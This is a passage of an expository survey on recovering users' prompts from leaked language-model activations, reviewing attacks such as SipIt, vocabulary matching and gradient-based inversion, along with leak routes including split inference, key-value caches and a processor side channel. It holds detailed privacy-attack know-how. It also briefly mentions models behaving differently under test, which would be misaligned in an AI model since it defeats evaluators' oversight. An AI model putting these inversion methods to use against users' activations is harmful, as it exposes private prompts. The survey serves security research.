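# Recovering prompts from language model activations when the model's weights are secret

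## Activations, how they leak, and what an attacker may know

Activation inversion means recovering a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, converts a prompt into long lists of numbers, called activations (many papers say hidden states or internal states), and uses them to work out its reply. Activations look like noise to people, and system designers have often treated them as safe to transmit. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the usual assumption behind this practice, which is that activations are an opaque encoding from which nobody can recover the original words.

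That assumption fails against an attacker who also has the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model computes. Such an attacker can often recover the prompt exactly. But many companies keep their weights secret. In the secret-weight setting, an attacker has activations from a target model but does not know its weights. How much harder recovery becomes depends on which activations leaked and what else the attacker has to work with.

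### From a prompt to activations

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. In *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025) give the example "It is in the spirit", which the tokenizer for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, splits into five tokens numbered 1026, 318, 287, 262 and 4437, out of 50,257 possible ones. The model then uses a table to convert each number into a vector, the token embedding, which has 1,280 entries in the version of GPT-2 they describe. This vector does not yet depend on the surrounding tokens, so anyone with a copy of the table can find the vector in it and identify the token.

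The embeddings next pass through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector per token position and puts out one vector per position, mixing in information from earlier positions as it goes. The vector at position i after a given layer is the activation for that position and layer, and it depends on every token so far:

aᵢ = F(b₁, b₂, …, bᵢ)

Here b₁ to bᵢ are the token embeddings, and F is all the layers up to the one in question, including their weights. An attacker with the weights can compute F for any guess at the prompt and compare the result with the leaked activation aᵢ. An attacker without the weights can't check guesses this way because they don't know F.

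After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. It uses these scores to pick the next token, adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

The activation aᵢ depends on all the text up to position i, but mostly on the token at position i, at least in the early layers. Luo, Yu and Xiao ran "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" through GPT-2 and Llama-3.2, an open model from Meta, both as written and with "cat" in place of "dog", and compared the activations after the first layer. The activations must be identical at the first three positions, since a later token cannot affect an earlier position. They differed greatly at the fourth position, where the word changed, and much less at the positions after it.

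These vectors can also hold far more information than the prompt contains. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) attacks models including Llama-3 8B, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A thousand-token prompt therefore produces about four million numbers at every layer. Recovering the prompt requires identifying only a thousand tokens from a vocabulary of a little over 120,000, or about 17 bits per token.

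That arithmetic holds when the full set leaks, one activation for each position. Sometimes an attacker gets only the last token's vector. Training has shaped that vector for predicting the next token, so any information it retains about a word forty positions back is more or less incidental. In other cases the attacker gets a pooled sentence embedding. An embedding model typically averages its vectors over all positions into one vector for the whole text, and it is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Dong and colleagues stress that such embeddings track meaning closely, while activations inside a language model serve as input to the next step of the computation. An attack's success or failure on one of these three kinds of leak is weak evidence about how it would do on the others.

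### Where outsiders get to see them

Large models do not fit on most people's hardware. Split inference gets around this by running the first layers on one machine and the rest on others, so activations pass between them. In *Petals* (2022), Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues built a system in which the user's computer keeps only the embedding table and strangers' computers run the layers. In one test, 14 servers across Europe and North America, some of them personal machines, jointly ran BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. The first server receives the token embeddings themselves, so it can recover the tokens by looking them up in the embedding table. Borzunov and colleagues warned that machines serving the first layers can recover the input tokens, and told people with sensitive data to use only servers they trust. Later systems have not focused on privacy either. *Privacy-Aware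 Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) describes EdgeShard and exo, which spread a model over assorted consumer and edge devices, as built for throughput and efficient use of hardware.

Petals serves models with public weights. Some weights are secret, however, when a client fine-tunes its own layers and does not share them, or when an operator gives each server only the layers it runs. *LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) studies the first case.

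Safety auditors may also see activations, because detectors that read them can flag factual errors or attempts to bypass a model's restrictions. Dong and colleagues warn that an outside auditor could secretly store the activations and invert them later. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access of this kind as "currently highly limited", but evaluators are pressing for more. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that developers should provide intermediate activations by default wherever evaluators can reasonably suspect that a model behaves differently under test. Because developers worry about their trade secrets, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes secure hardware that lets evaluators see internal signals but not the raw parameters, which closely matches the secret-weight setting. An evaluator that runs its own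 test prompts already knows them, so inversion becomes a privacy problem only when the auditor monitors real users' traffic.

Activations can also leak through the key-value cache. To avoid redoing work for each new token, a model stores a key vector and a value vector for each position at every layer. Each is the activation entering that layer's attention step (the step that mixes positions) multiplied by a weight matrix, and the key is also rotated to encode its position. The cache is therefore a lightly transformed record of the activations at every position. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that services encrypt their traffic with users but almost always store and move the cache in plaintext, because caches run to gigabytes and encryption would slow replies too much. Even services that run the model inside a hardware-protected enclave move the cache outside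 it for speed, where the cloud provider can read it. A provider that runs its own closed model already has the weights, so their secrecy matters mainly against others, such as an intruder in the storage system. An outsider who can only time the service's responses has a much harder task than either, because a common memory scheme shares caches in blocks of 16 tokens and the attacker must guess a whole block correctly before any timing difference appears.

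Embedding services leak by design because they sell vectors. A customer sends text, receives a dense vector and often stores it in a database for later search. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* also describes retrieval systems that precompute and cache activations for sensitive documents. Politis and Pappas list freed GPU memory, logs, crash dumps and backups among the places where an attacker might read activations.

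### Reading an activation off a processor

The newest route, from October 2026, is physical and works on a device that sends no data. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) ran LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model with public weights, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. They held a probe against the underside of the board, over the processor, and recorded the magnetic field while the processor multiplied the final activation by the matrix that produces vocabulary scores. That step lasts about 22.5 milliseconds and gave them about 11 million samples per recording.

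They turned each recording into a spectrogram, a picture of signal strength by time and frequency, and trained an image-recognition network to predict the final activation from it. Only the last token's activation leaks, as a single vector of 2,048 numbers. To recover the prompt from that vector, they trained an inverter, a model that turns activations back into text. Because the model's weights were public, they could create the training data without access to a victim's device. They ran prompts, most of them from public datasets, through their own copy of the model and saved the resulting vectors, which produced 2,688,674 prompt–vector pairs. They used about 95% of the pairs for training.

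On roughly a thousand test prompts (the paper prints "1.024"), the recovered text had a mean cosine similarity of 0.82 with the true prompt, where 1 means that the vectors representing their meanings point in the same direction. The prompt's exact secret keyword appeared in 88.7% of the recovered texts. The misses were often close, such as "influen" for "influenza" and "sleep" for "sadness".

These figures probably overstate how well the attack works. Every test prompt had the form "Say the words 'hello X' and nothing else, with no punctuation", and only X changed. X was also the token the model was about to produce. The model uses the vector to predict that token, so finding X in it is close to reading the model's output. The study did not include the harder test of recovering prompt text that the reply never repeats. On words the team had not recorded for training, the attack ranked the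 correct output token among its top 100 candidates (of 128,256) in 67% of recordings, and among its top five in 0.0%.

The attack also needed many recordings. With 250 per word, the network that predicts activations did no better than chance, and it took 2,000 per word to reach 94.3% accuracy on the output token for words in the training set. Alhalawani and colleagues also fixed the processor's clock speed and used a hardware trigger to line the recordings up, and a real attacker would need substitutes for both. If the model's weights were secret, the attacker would also lack the 2.7 million pairs, the true activations used to label the recordings, and the matrix that turns a vector into token scores, all of which this form of the attack needs.

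### Three meanings of "black-box"

Researchers call attacks without weights "black-box", but they use the term for quite different situations. Dong and colleagues use it when the weights are unknown but the attacker sees the activations and may also run its own text through the model. Luo, Yu and Xiao use it similarly, for an attacker who knows only the parts of the model that it hosts. In *PTP*, Suhail and Naidu (2026) use it for an attacker who cannot see the activations either and works from the text that the model writes. Luo, Shao and colleagues use it for an attacker who has a leaked cache and the weights of an unrelated model. The basic version of their attack sends no queries to the target.

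Auditors add to the confusion by using "white-box" more broadly. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists both activations and weights under white-box access, and Apollo Research, which asks for access to activations, also calls it white-box. An evaluator who sees activations but not weights would have white-box access by Apollo's definition and black-box access by Dong and colleagues' definition. In the stricter usage, white-box means that the attacker knows the target's weights, at least up to the layer it observes.

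### Levels of access

Politis and Pappas record what an attacker observes separately from what it knows, which avoids most of this confusion. Under their scheme, the attacker observes activations from the target model in each of the first five levels below, and these levels differ in what else the attacker has. In the last level, the attacker doesn't observe the activations.

| Level of access | What the attacker has to work with |
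|---|---|
| Exact weights | The target's own weights, at least up to the observed layer |
| Public base model | The weights of an open model from which someone made the target by fine-tuning or merging |
| Query access | The ability to run chosen text through the target and see the resulting activations |
| A few paired examples | Some texts together with the target's activations for them, and no way to make more |
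| Unpaired examples | A pile of the target's activations and a pile of ordinary text, with nothing to connect the two |
| Outputs only | The target's replies or next-token probabilities, and no activations |

Attackers' query access varies widely. Luo, Yu and Xiao consider three attackers: one with unlimited queries and sample text from the same domain as the victim's prompts, one with unlimited queries and text from a different domain, and one with a small query budget and no sample text. With enough queries, an attacker can train an inverter much as the Raspberry Pi team did, except that the target model produces the pairs of text and activations. An attacker may also get a few pairs by accident, for instance when someone publishes a document whose activations the attacker has already captured.

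The rows are not strictly ordered by attacker strength. An attacker who has identified the base model may also have query access, and it is hard to say in general whether the weights of a closely related model help an attacker more than a thousand pairs from the target.

### Scoring a recovery

Suppose an attack on the prompt "Please send the results to Dana by noon" returns "Please send the results to Dave by noon". If each word is one token, seven of the eight tokens are right, so token recovery, the share of prompt tokens recovered correctly at their positions, is 87.5%. Exact match, the share of prompts recovered with every token correct, is zero. Exact match is the fairer score if the attacker wanted to know who gets the results, because the attack got the name wrong.

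Now suppose the attack returns "send the results to Dana by noon". It has lost one harmless word, but every word after it has moved up a place, so token recovery by position drops to zero. Token F1 handles this better, giving a score of 0.93. It measures the overlap between recovered and true tokens, and penalizes both missed and made-up tokens. However, a score based on overlap alone can give a perfect score to the right words in the wrong order.

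The gap between token recovery and exact match widens with length, because each additional token is another chance for an error. On 32-token passages with GPT-2, Politis and Pappas recovered 94.20% of tokens but only 13.71% of passages in full. If errors were independent, that token recovery rate would give about 15% of passages in full. By the same calculation, a thousand-token prompt at 99% token recovery would have less than a one in ten thousand chance of being recovered perfectly.

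An attack can therefore recover much of a prompt even when its exact-match rate is low. Politis and Pappas also tested a defence that blends each activation with a decoy. Against this defence, the attack recovered at most 1.48% of passages exactly, but it still recovered 83% to 91% of the tokens and 48% to 66% of the personal names. Token recovery also needs to be compared with a baseline, because always guessing the most common token scores 2.64% on their Wikipedia text and 20.31% on their source code. A score of 25% would be a real leak on the Wikipedia text but little better than that guess on the source code.

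Some studies instead report semantic similarity, which they measure by embedding the recovered text and the true text and comparing the two vectors. The 0.82 from the Raspberry Pi is one such score. This measure suits attacks that return paraphrases, but the score would barely change if an attack confused the names Dana and Dave.

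## How the attack works when the weights are known

An attacker can recover a prompt exactly only if no other prompt gives the same activations. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never do, even though a model's layers rescale vectors to a standard size and blend information from different positions, which can turn different inputs into the same output. ("Injective" means that different inputs always give different outputs.) Several teams have built attacks that depend on this property, some before the proof appeared.

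### Why prompts do not collide

There are only finitely many prompts up to any given length, so a model can map many points in the space of possible inputs to the same activations and still give every prompt different activations. Similarly, many points in a room share a shadow because a shadow flattens three dimensions into two, but a few thousand specks of dust will each cast a separate shadow unless the light comes from certain exact directions.

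The theorem covers decoder-only models, in which each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. GPT-2, Llama and most current chatbots are of this kind. Write θ for all the model's weights and r(s; θ) for the final-layer activation at the last position of a prompt s. Then, with probability one,

s ≠ s′ ⇒ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for every pair of prompts up to a fixed maximum length. The theorem assumes that the developer draws the starting weights at random from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, and then trains the model for a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. It also assumes that every component of the model is real-analytic, meaning that near any point a power series gives the function exactly. This rules out corners and jumps, but the usual ingredients of a language model qualify. The remaining conditions are trivial for real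 models: vectors with at least four entries, and at least one attention head (a unit that moves information between positions) in each layer.

The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their activations as a function of the weights:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The two prompts collide at weights where h is zero. Because h is real-analytic, either it is zero everywhere or its zeros form a set of measure zero, which has no volume in the space of weights, just as a curve drawn on paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights where h is not zero. If the prompts differ in their last token or in length, the construction makes the layers pass their input through unchanged and gives the two endings different vectors. If the prompts differ only earlier, it sets one attention head so that the last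 position draws almost entirely on the first position where they differ. Randomly drawn weights therefore have probability zero of making the two prompts collide. Because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that any pair collides is also zero.

Training preserves this property, even though it moves the weights deliberately. One step of gradient descent replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η the step size. Nikolaou and colleagues show that this map is locally reversible everywhere except on another set of measure zero, so it cannot flatten a region of weight space that has volume into one that has none. If the weights avoid collisions with probability one before training, they therefore still do after any finite number of steps. The same argument works for mini-batches, whatever examples the developer puts in them.

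A developer could still create collisions on purpose, for example by giving two vocabulary entries the same embedding. The proof covers plain and mini-batch gradient descent, but developers usually train large models with a variant called Adam. It also assumes that weights and activations have unlimited precision, while real computers round them. Rounding matters most to an attacker, because the theorem guarantees that activations differ but does not guarantee how large the difference is, and a difference smaller than the rounding error would be useless.

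Nikolaou and colleagues therefore measured how far apart different prompts' activations are. They ran 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, general web text and computer code through several models and compared the last activation for every pair, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' activations was 0.001 after the first layer, a thousand times the threshold for a collision, and 0.620 after the last layer.

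Randomly chosen texts are an easy test, though, because an attacker mostly needs to tell apart prompts that are identical except for one token. A second experiment came closer to this task, using GPT-2 Small and Gemma-3-1B, an open Google model. The team took the ten prompts with the closest activations, added every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting activations. Again there were no collisions, among more than 343 billion pairs per model. Compressing a model's weights to 4 bits each, a kind of rounding that the theorem does not cover, produced no collisions either. In three models, it widened the smallest gap between activations by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.1.

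The theorem implies that the last position's vector is enough, in principle, to identify the whole prompt, but it does not give a fast way to find the prompt from that vector. Nikolaou and colleagues leave that problem open, and their own algorithm needs the activation at every position.

### Recovering one token at a time

The SipIt algorithm relies on the fact that later tokens cannot affect earlier activations. Suppose the prompt is "It is in the spirit" and the model is GPT-2. The first activation depends only on the first token, so SipIt picks a candidate from the vocabulary, runs it through the layers, and compares the result with the first leaked activation. If the two differ by more than a small tolerance, SipIt tries another candidate. When SipIt tries "It", the activations match, so it keeps "It" as the first token. SipIt then runs "It" followed by a candidate for the second token,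 compares the result with the second leaked activation, and continues in this way to the end of the prompt.

The search takes at most T × |V| trials, where T is the number of tokens in the prompt and |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For a 20-token prompt on GPT-2, that is about a million trials. Checking every possible 20-token prompt would take about 10⁹⁴.

SipIt rarely needs the full million because it uses a gradient to choose which candidates to try first. It puts an adjustable vector in place of the unknown token, and the gradient shows how to change that vector to bring the resulting activation closer to the leaked one. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, the released code tests the nearest real token after every adjustment, rules it out if it fails, and stops as soon as one succeeds.

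Nikolaou and colleagues tested SipIt on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, of which 90 were meaningful sentences and 10 were random tokens. It recovered every prompt in full, in an average of 28 seconds on one data-centre GPU, although the times varied widely. The same search with candidates in random order also recovered every prompt, but took 3,890 seconds. HardPrompts, an older gradient method for finding prompts, recovered none of them in over 100 minutes per prompt. On prompts of 20 to 200 tokens, SipIt's running time rose only slightly from the first layer to the last.

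SipIt can tolerate small errors in the leaked activations. Let Δ be the distance between the two closest activations that different candidates could produce at a given position. If the error in the leaked activation is below Δ/2, SipIt still picks the right token because the true candidate is nearer than any other. To test tolerance to rounding, the team used 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and 50 prompts of ten tokens each. SipIt again recovered every token, in about 112 seconds per prompt for Mistral and 549 for Llama, whose vocabulary is four times as large. It tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token in both cases. However, if the attacker's copy has the same compression as the target, both compute the same activations. The result would then show that different tokens still produce distinct activations when the weights are rounded, but would be only weak evidence about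 an attacker whose weights differ from the target's.

### Letting a language model order the guesses

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) had already presented a very similar attack, vocabulary matching, in *Hidden No More* at the ICML machine-learning conference. Their main targets were privacy schemes that shuffle activations before revealing them, but they started with unshuffled activations. Like SipIt, the attack fixes the tokens found so far, tries candidates for the next position, and looks for a matching activation. According to an earlier version of the paper, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), the attack requires the model's weights, a decoder-only model, activations that rarely collide, and a way to reproduce the target's computation.

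That last requirement is hard to meet even with the right weights. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and GPUs do not always add in the same order. Results also differ between types of hardware. The attack therefore accepts a token when the sum of the absolute differences between the two activations is below a threshold. If no token passes, it takes the closest one.

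The blog post *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference*, by Pal, Choi and colleagues, explains the trade-off in setting the threshold. The attacker may reject the correct token if the threshold is too low, but if it is too high, several tokens may pass and the attacker has to follow each of them. With an average of M matches per position, a prompt of N tokens has about Mᴺ possible readings, so even two matches per position would give a 50-token prompt about 10¹⁵ of them. The team tuned the threshold on 50 sample prompts and easily found values that avoided both problems.

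Vocabulary matching orders its candidates with a proposal model rather than with gradients. The proposal model, which in the team's tests was the target model itself, ranks candidates by how likely they are to follow the text recovered so far. After "It is in the", for instance, it would rank "spirit" well ahead of most of the vocabulary. This ordering cut the average number of candidates tried per position from half the vocabulary to about 100. Together with reusing earlier computation, it reduced the time to recover a 50-token prompt from many hours to about two minutes.

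Thomas and colleagues tried the attack on 1,000 passages of educational web text, each cut to at most 50 tokens, using activations from six layers. On Gemma-2-2B, the attack recovered 100% of the passages exactly at all six layers. On Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered 100% at layers up to 16, 99.9% at layer 21 and 99.7% at layer 26. Smaller trials with prompts of more than 200 tokens gave similar results.

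The rare failures came from unexpected line breaks and hyphens, or accidental repetitions such as "the price price was high". The proposal model ranked a wrong token near the top of the list, and the attack accepted it because its activation fell within the threshold, even though the right token would usually have been a closer match. Searching the whole vocabulary would avoid these errors but take much more computation. The published procedure instead stops at the first acceptable match, although Nikolaou and colleagues later described it as having to score every token before choosing one.

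### Searching between the tokens

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* also works one position at a time, but lets the adjustable vector move freely until the search ends. The attack then looks up the real tokens nearest to that vector, runs each through the model, and accepts the first that reproduces the leaked activation. If none does, it accepts the nearest token.

On ten-token prompts and the last layer of GPT-2 Small, exact match was 66.9% with 1,000 adjustment steps per token and up to 2,000 candidates. It rose to 97.5% with 2,000 steps and up to 10,000 candidates. The paper credits the larger number of candidates, but the extra steps probably account for more than half of the improvement, since the paper reports about 84% with 2,000 steps and 2,000 candidates. Ten thousand candidates is a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so on the hardest tokens the attack comes fairly close to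 an exhaustive search.

On the same 100 prompts, SipIt recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, while the freely moving search recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token on its best settings. With the slower method, an attacker can tell whether a recovery succeeded, and where it went wrong, without seeing the original text. After choosing each token, the method computes the mismatch between the activation that this token produces and the leaked one. For a correct prompt, the running total of these mismatches stays around 10⁻¹¹. At the first wrong token the total jumps, and it keeps climbing because the wrong token affects every later activation. By the end of a prompt, the totals for correct and incorrect recoveries differ by about ten orders of magnitude.

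Most of the tokens the attack failed to recover were "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Common tokens like these have embeddings that lie close together, so a small error in the vector leads to the wrong token. The attack recovered names, technical terms and digits, which are usually the more sensitive parts of a prompt, more reliably because their embeddings are more widely spaced. The paper suggests that randomly generated passwords may be easier to recover than ordinary prose for the same reason, but it reports no tests of this.

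### Recovering every token at once

Dong and colleagues adjust the vectors at all positions together. Their simpler attack, Embedding Recovery, starts with a vector of zeros at each position and runs these vectors through the target's layers. It measures how far the resulting activations are from the leaked ones and uses gradients to adjust the input vectors, keeping the weights fixed. After up to 50,000 such steps, it replaces each vector with the token whose embedding points in the most similar direction. The recovered vectors tend to grow longer than real embeddings, so the attack can add a penalty to keep them similar.

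This works well for shallow layers, but for deeper ones the gradient passes back through more layers and can grow enormously. At layer 8 of Llama-2, Dong and colleagues measured gradients of around 10¹², which make the search unstable.

The second attack, Token Basis Selection, is meant for these deeper layers. It computes a set of perpendicular directions from the embedding table and represents each unknown embedding as a weighted sum of them. The attack searches for the coefficients of this sum and passes the result through an arctangent function to keep its values within bounds. For Llama-3, it has to find 4,096 coefficients per position, compared with more than 120,000 for an older method that assigns a coefficient to every token in the vocabulary. Embedding Recovery also has 4,096 unknowns per position, because a Llama-3 embedding has that many entries. The advantage of Token Basis Selection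 over Embedding Recovery is that the gradients stay manageable. Since switching to perpendicular directions does not by itself shrink a gradient, the bound and a non-zero starting point may matter more than the directions.

The table gives results on Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, for 479 short prompts of at most 63 tokens.

| Layer | Attack | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Embedding Recovery | 52.6% | 88.2 |
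| 8 | Embedding Recovery | 6.1% | 87.9 |
| 8 | Token Basis Selection | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| 16 | Token Basis Selection | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| 24 | Token Basis Selection | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| 32 | Token Basis Selection | 4.0% | 56.0 |

At layer 8, Embedding Recovery found most of the tokens but got almost every prompt slightly wrong, often by adding stray characters to items such as dates. At layer 16, its F1 was only 7.6 on a sample of 200 prompts. The older method that weighs every token scored zero even at layer 2.

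Dong and colleagues partly attribute the decline with depth to deep activations containing less of the original text. This is hard to accept because vocabulary matching recovered 99.7% of prompts exactly from layer 26 of another Llama model. The models and prompts were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that deep activations still contain the text and that gradient descent on a whole prompt often gets stuck before finding it. Token F1 was also higher at layer 24 than at layer 16, which does not fit a steady loss of information.

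The attacks on whole prompts extend to much longer texts. Dong and colleagues ran Token Basis Selection on activations from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, using the 25 longest prompts in each of four collections. With their best settings, F1 was 97.9 on mental-health questions, 96.7 on other medical questions, and 92.1 and 94.5 on two sets of programming problems. The attack recovered none of these prompts exactly. In one, it returned "boyfriend" instead of "friend"; the embedding of "friend" was the third closest to the recovered vector.

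The attack recovered the longest prompt, a medical consultation of 4,112 tokens, with an F1 of 86.88. Roughly one token in eight, or more than 500, was wrong or missing, though Dong and colleagues call the result nearly perfect. A reader could follow the patient's story but would need to be careful with any particular dose or date.

The attack works better on some models than on others. On long programming prompts, it exactly recovered 64% of one collection and 50% of the other from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from Alibaba. With the general-purpose Qwen2.5, it exactly recovered 12.9% of the first collection. It worked better on both than on Llama-3, and Dong and colleagues suspect this is because Qwen's attention step adds learned constants that Llama's lacks. They did not test this, since it would have required training a model from scratch. In their tests, a 70-billion-parameter Llama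 model was at least as easy to invert as the 8-billion one, although the attack took seven times as long and used ten times as much memory.

### A simpler attack on split inference

In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) study split inference with a server that knows all the weights, including those of the layers on the user's device. Their attack, ActInv, closely resembles Embedding Recovery. Both adjust all the input vectors together and look up the nearest tokens at the end, but ActInv starts from the embeddings of random real tokens instead of zeros and compares activations by their direction.

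These modest changes seem to be enough to recover most of a prompt, at least from activations near the start of the model. Fan and colleagues tested ActInv on activations taken after five layers of open models from the Qwen3 and Falcon3 families. The prompts were general questions averaging 36 tokens and medical questions averaging 112. ActInv recovered between 98.4% and 99.9% of the prompts' tokens on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. Its worst result was about 92%, on the smallest Falcon3 model.

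Running more layers on the user's device made prompts somewhat harder to recover. Fan and colleagues tested this with half the activation values set to zero as a defence. On the smallest Qwen3 model, going from two layers to seven reduced the share of true tokens recovered from 98.9% to 69.8% on the general questions. Without the zeroing, the extra layers would reduce recovery by less.

Fan and colleagues also compared ActInv with earlier attacks on Qwen3-8B. On the average of precision (the share of recovered tokens that are right) and recall (the share of true tokens recovered), ActInv scored 99.5 and Token Basis Selection 88.3, and each took about seven minutes per prompt. For the comparison with SipIt, they cut each prompt to a tenth of its length, leaving an average of three or four tokens. Accuracy was almost identical, but ActInv took 0.78 minutes per prompt and SipIt took 4.92. They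 argue that ActInv's advantage grows with prompt length, because its computation grows with the square of the number of tokens and SipIt's with the cube. Not all token-by-token attacks are slow. Vocabulary matching, which they left out of the comparison, takes about two minutes for 50 tokens, partly because it reuses earlier computation.

### The two jobs of the weights

In every one of these attacks, the weights let the attacker compute what a guess would have produced. With F again standing for the layers up to the leaked one, the attacker can calculate the mismatch between a guess g and the leaked activations a,

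D(g) = ‖F(g) − a‖

and look for a guess that brings it close to zero. A match confirms a token in SipIt and vocabulary matching, and a jump in the mismatch reveals an error in the freely moving search. In the attacks on whole prompts, D is the quantity that the attacker tries to reduce.

The attacker can also use the weights to compute the gradient of D and choose the next guess from it. The gradient shows which way to change each entry in the input vectors to bring the activations closer to the leaked ones. Computing it requires the weights of every layer, because the calculation works backwards from the mismatch through all of them.

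Attackers can sometimes do without gradients. Vocabulary matching gets its guesses from a proposal model, which in principle could be a language model other than the target. SipIt also recovered every GPT-2 prompt when it searched in random order, so gradients made that search faster but no more accurate. The attacks on whole prompts depend on gradients much more, because there are too many combinations of tokens to try them all. But every attack needs some way to compute F. A proposal model can rank "spirit" as a likely next word after "It is in the", but the attacker still has to run it through the target's layers to find out whether the user wrote it.

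## What is lost when the weights are unknown

Leaked activations still determine the prompt when the weights are secret, because the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues concerns the model's map from prompts to activations, and that map is the same whether or not an outsider has the weights. However, the attacker lacks F, the computation that connects each possible prompt to its activations.

Without the weights, the same activations could have come from many different prompts. Suppose the user wrote "Please send the results to Dana by noon", and a second model is identical to the target except that the embedding vectors for "Dana" and "Dave" are swapped. Given the same sentence with "Dave" in place of "Dana", the second model would produce exactly the same activations. An attacker who doesn't know which model the leak came from can't tell which name the user wrote. The same argument applies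 to any other rearrangement of the embedding vectors among the tokens, so someone who knew nothing about the weights could learn little from this leak beyond the prompt's length.

F depends only on the layers before the leak, so a server in a split-inference system doesn't need to know the later layers to compute it. But the server can't compute F exactly if even one layer on the user's device is unknown.

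Attackers who don't have the weights usually still know something. They may have a surrogate, which is a model they use in place of the target, or some texts and the activations the target produced on each.

### How accurate a surrogate must be

A surrogate only needs to approximate the target's activations well enough that the right token is still the closest match.

Suppose the attacker has correctly recovered the text so far and wants the next token. Write F(v) for the activation that the target would produce if the next token were v, and S(v) for the surrogate's version. Let Δ be the smallest distance between F(v) and F(v′) for any two different candidates, as in SipIt's guarantee. If the true token is w, the leaked activation is F(w). Suppose finally that the surrogate's error is below Δ/2 for every candidate:

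‖S(v) − F(v)‖ < Δ/2 for all v

Then the candidate whose surrogate activation is nearest to the leaked one is always w. For the true token, the distance is just the surrogate's error:

‖S(w) − F(w)‖ < Δ/2

For any other candidate v, the triangle inequality (going from one point to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly) gives

‖S(v) − F(w)‖ ≥ ‖F(v) − F(w)‖ − ‖S(v) − F(v)‖ > Δ − Δ/2 = Δ/2

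The true token is therefore less than Δ/2 away, and every other token is more than Δ/2 away.

SipIt's guarantee allows for a single error in the leaked activation at each position. Using a surrogate model introduces a separate error for each candidate. An attacker facing both kinds of error needs them to add up to less than Δ/2.

The guarantee fails when the surrogate's errors exceed Δ/2. For example, if the true token's activation is at 0 on a line and its nearest rival's is at 2, then Δ is 2. A surrogate with errors of 1.1 could put the true token at −1.1 and the rival at 0.9. The rival would then be closer to the leaked activation at 0, so the attacker would choose it. This is the worst case, in which the errors move the rival towards the leaked activation and the true token away from it. In thousands of dimensions, an error in a random direction is usually almost perpendicular to the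 direction of any particular rival, so an attack could succeed with errors well above Δ/2. But a real surrogate's errors are unlikely to be random, so their effect has to be measured.

To avoid scoring the whole vocabulary, an attacker can accept the first candidate within some tolerance, but must choose that tolerance without knowing Δ. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest starting with a small tolerance and raising it only when no token passes, or setting it from held-out activations. When the weights are secret, the second option requires the target model's activations for texts the attacker already knows.

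### How large the gap is

The distances given earlier for Llama-3.1-8B compare whole prompts, while Δ compares different next tokens after the same text, so those distances are not values of Δ. Some of the closest pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues inspected were pieces of code that differed only in the number of line breaks at the end. A token-by-token attack never has to distinguish two such prompts at a single position, because they have different lengths. The sample also contains few prompts that differ only in their last token, so the distances could be above or below Δ.

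A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to measuring Δ. The team appended each of 1,000 tokens to each of 100 prompts and ran the results through GPT-2 Small. For each prompt, they found the smallest distance between the activations of any two continuations. Averaged over the prompts, this distance was 1.85 after the first layer and rose steadily to 4.64 after the twelfth and last. If those values were Δ, a surrogate would need errors below about 0.93 at the first layer and 2.32 at the last.

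The true limits are probably tighter. A thousand tokens is only 2% of GPT-2's vocabulary and gives about half a million pairs per prompt, compared with 1.26 billion for the full vocabulary. Adding candidates can only shrink the smallest gap. Averaging over prompts also hides the prompts with the smallest gaps. The exhaustive test described earlier covered the full vocabulary, but it was designed to rule out collisions, and a gap well above the collision threshold could still be far too small for an imperfect surrogate.

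The distances don't carry over from one model to another either, because activations differ in scale between models. At the last layer, the smallest distance between whole prompts was more than 14 times as large in Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, as in Llama-3.1-8B. Larger distances at deeper layers don't necessarily make the attacker's task easier, because the surrogate's errors are likely to grow with depth too, as each layer takes in the slightly wrong output of the layer before.

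### After the first mistake

The Δ/2 condition assumes that every earlier token is right. Once the attacker accepts a wrong token, the surrogate computes later activations for the wrong text. The error at the next position is at most the surrogate's ordinary error plus the change that the wrong token makes to the target's activation. If this sum is below Δ/2, the attack still gets the next token right. Otherwise, it may make a second mistake, which adds to the error at the position after that.

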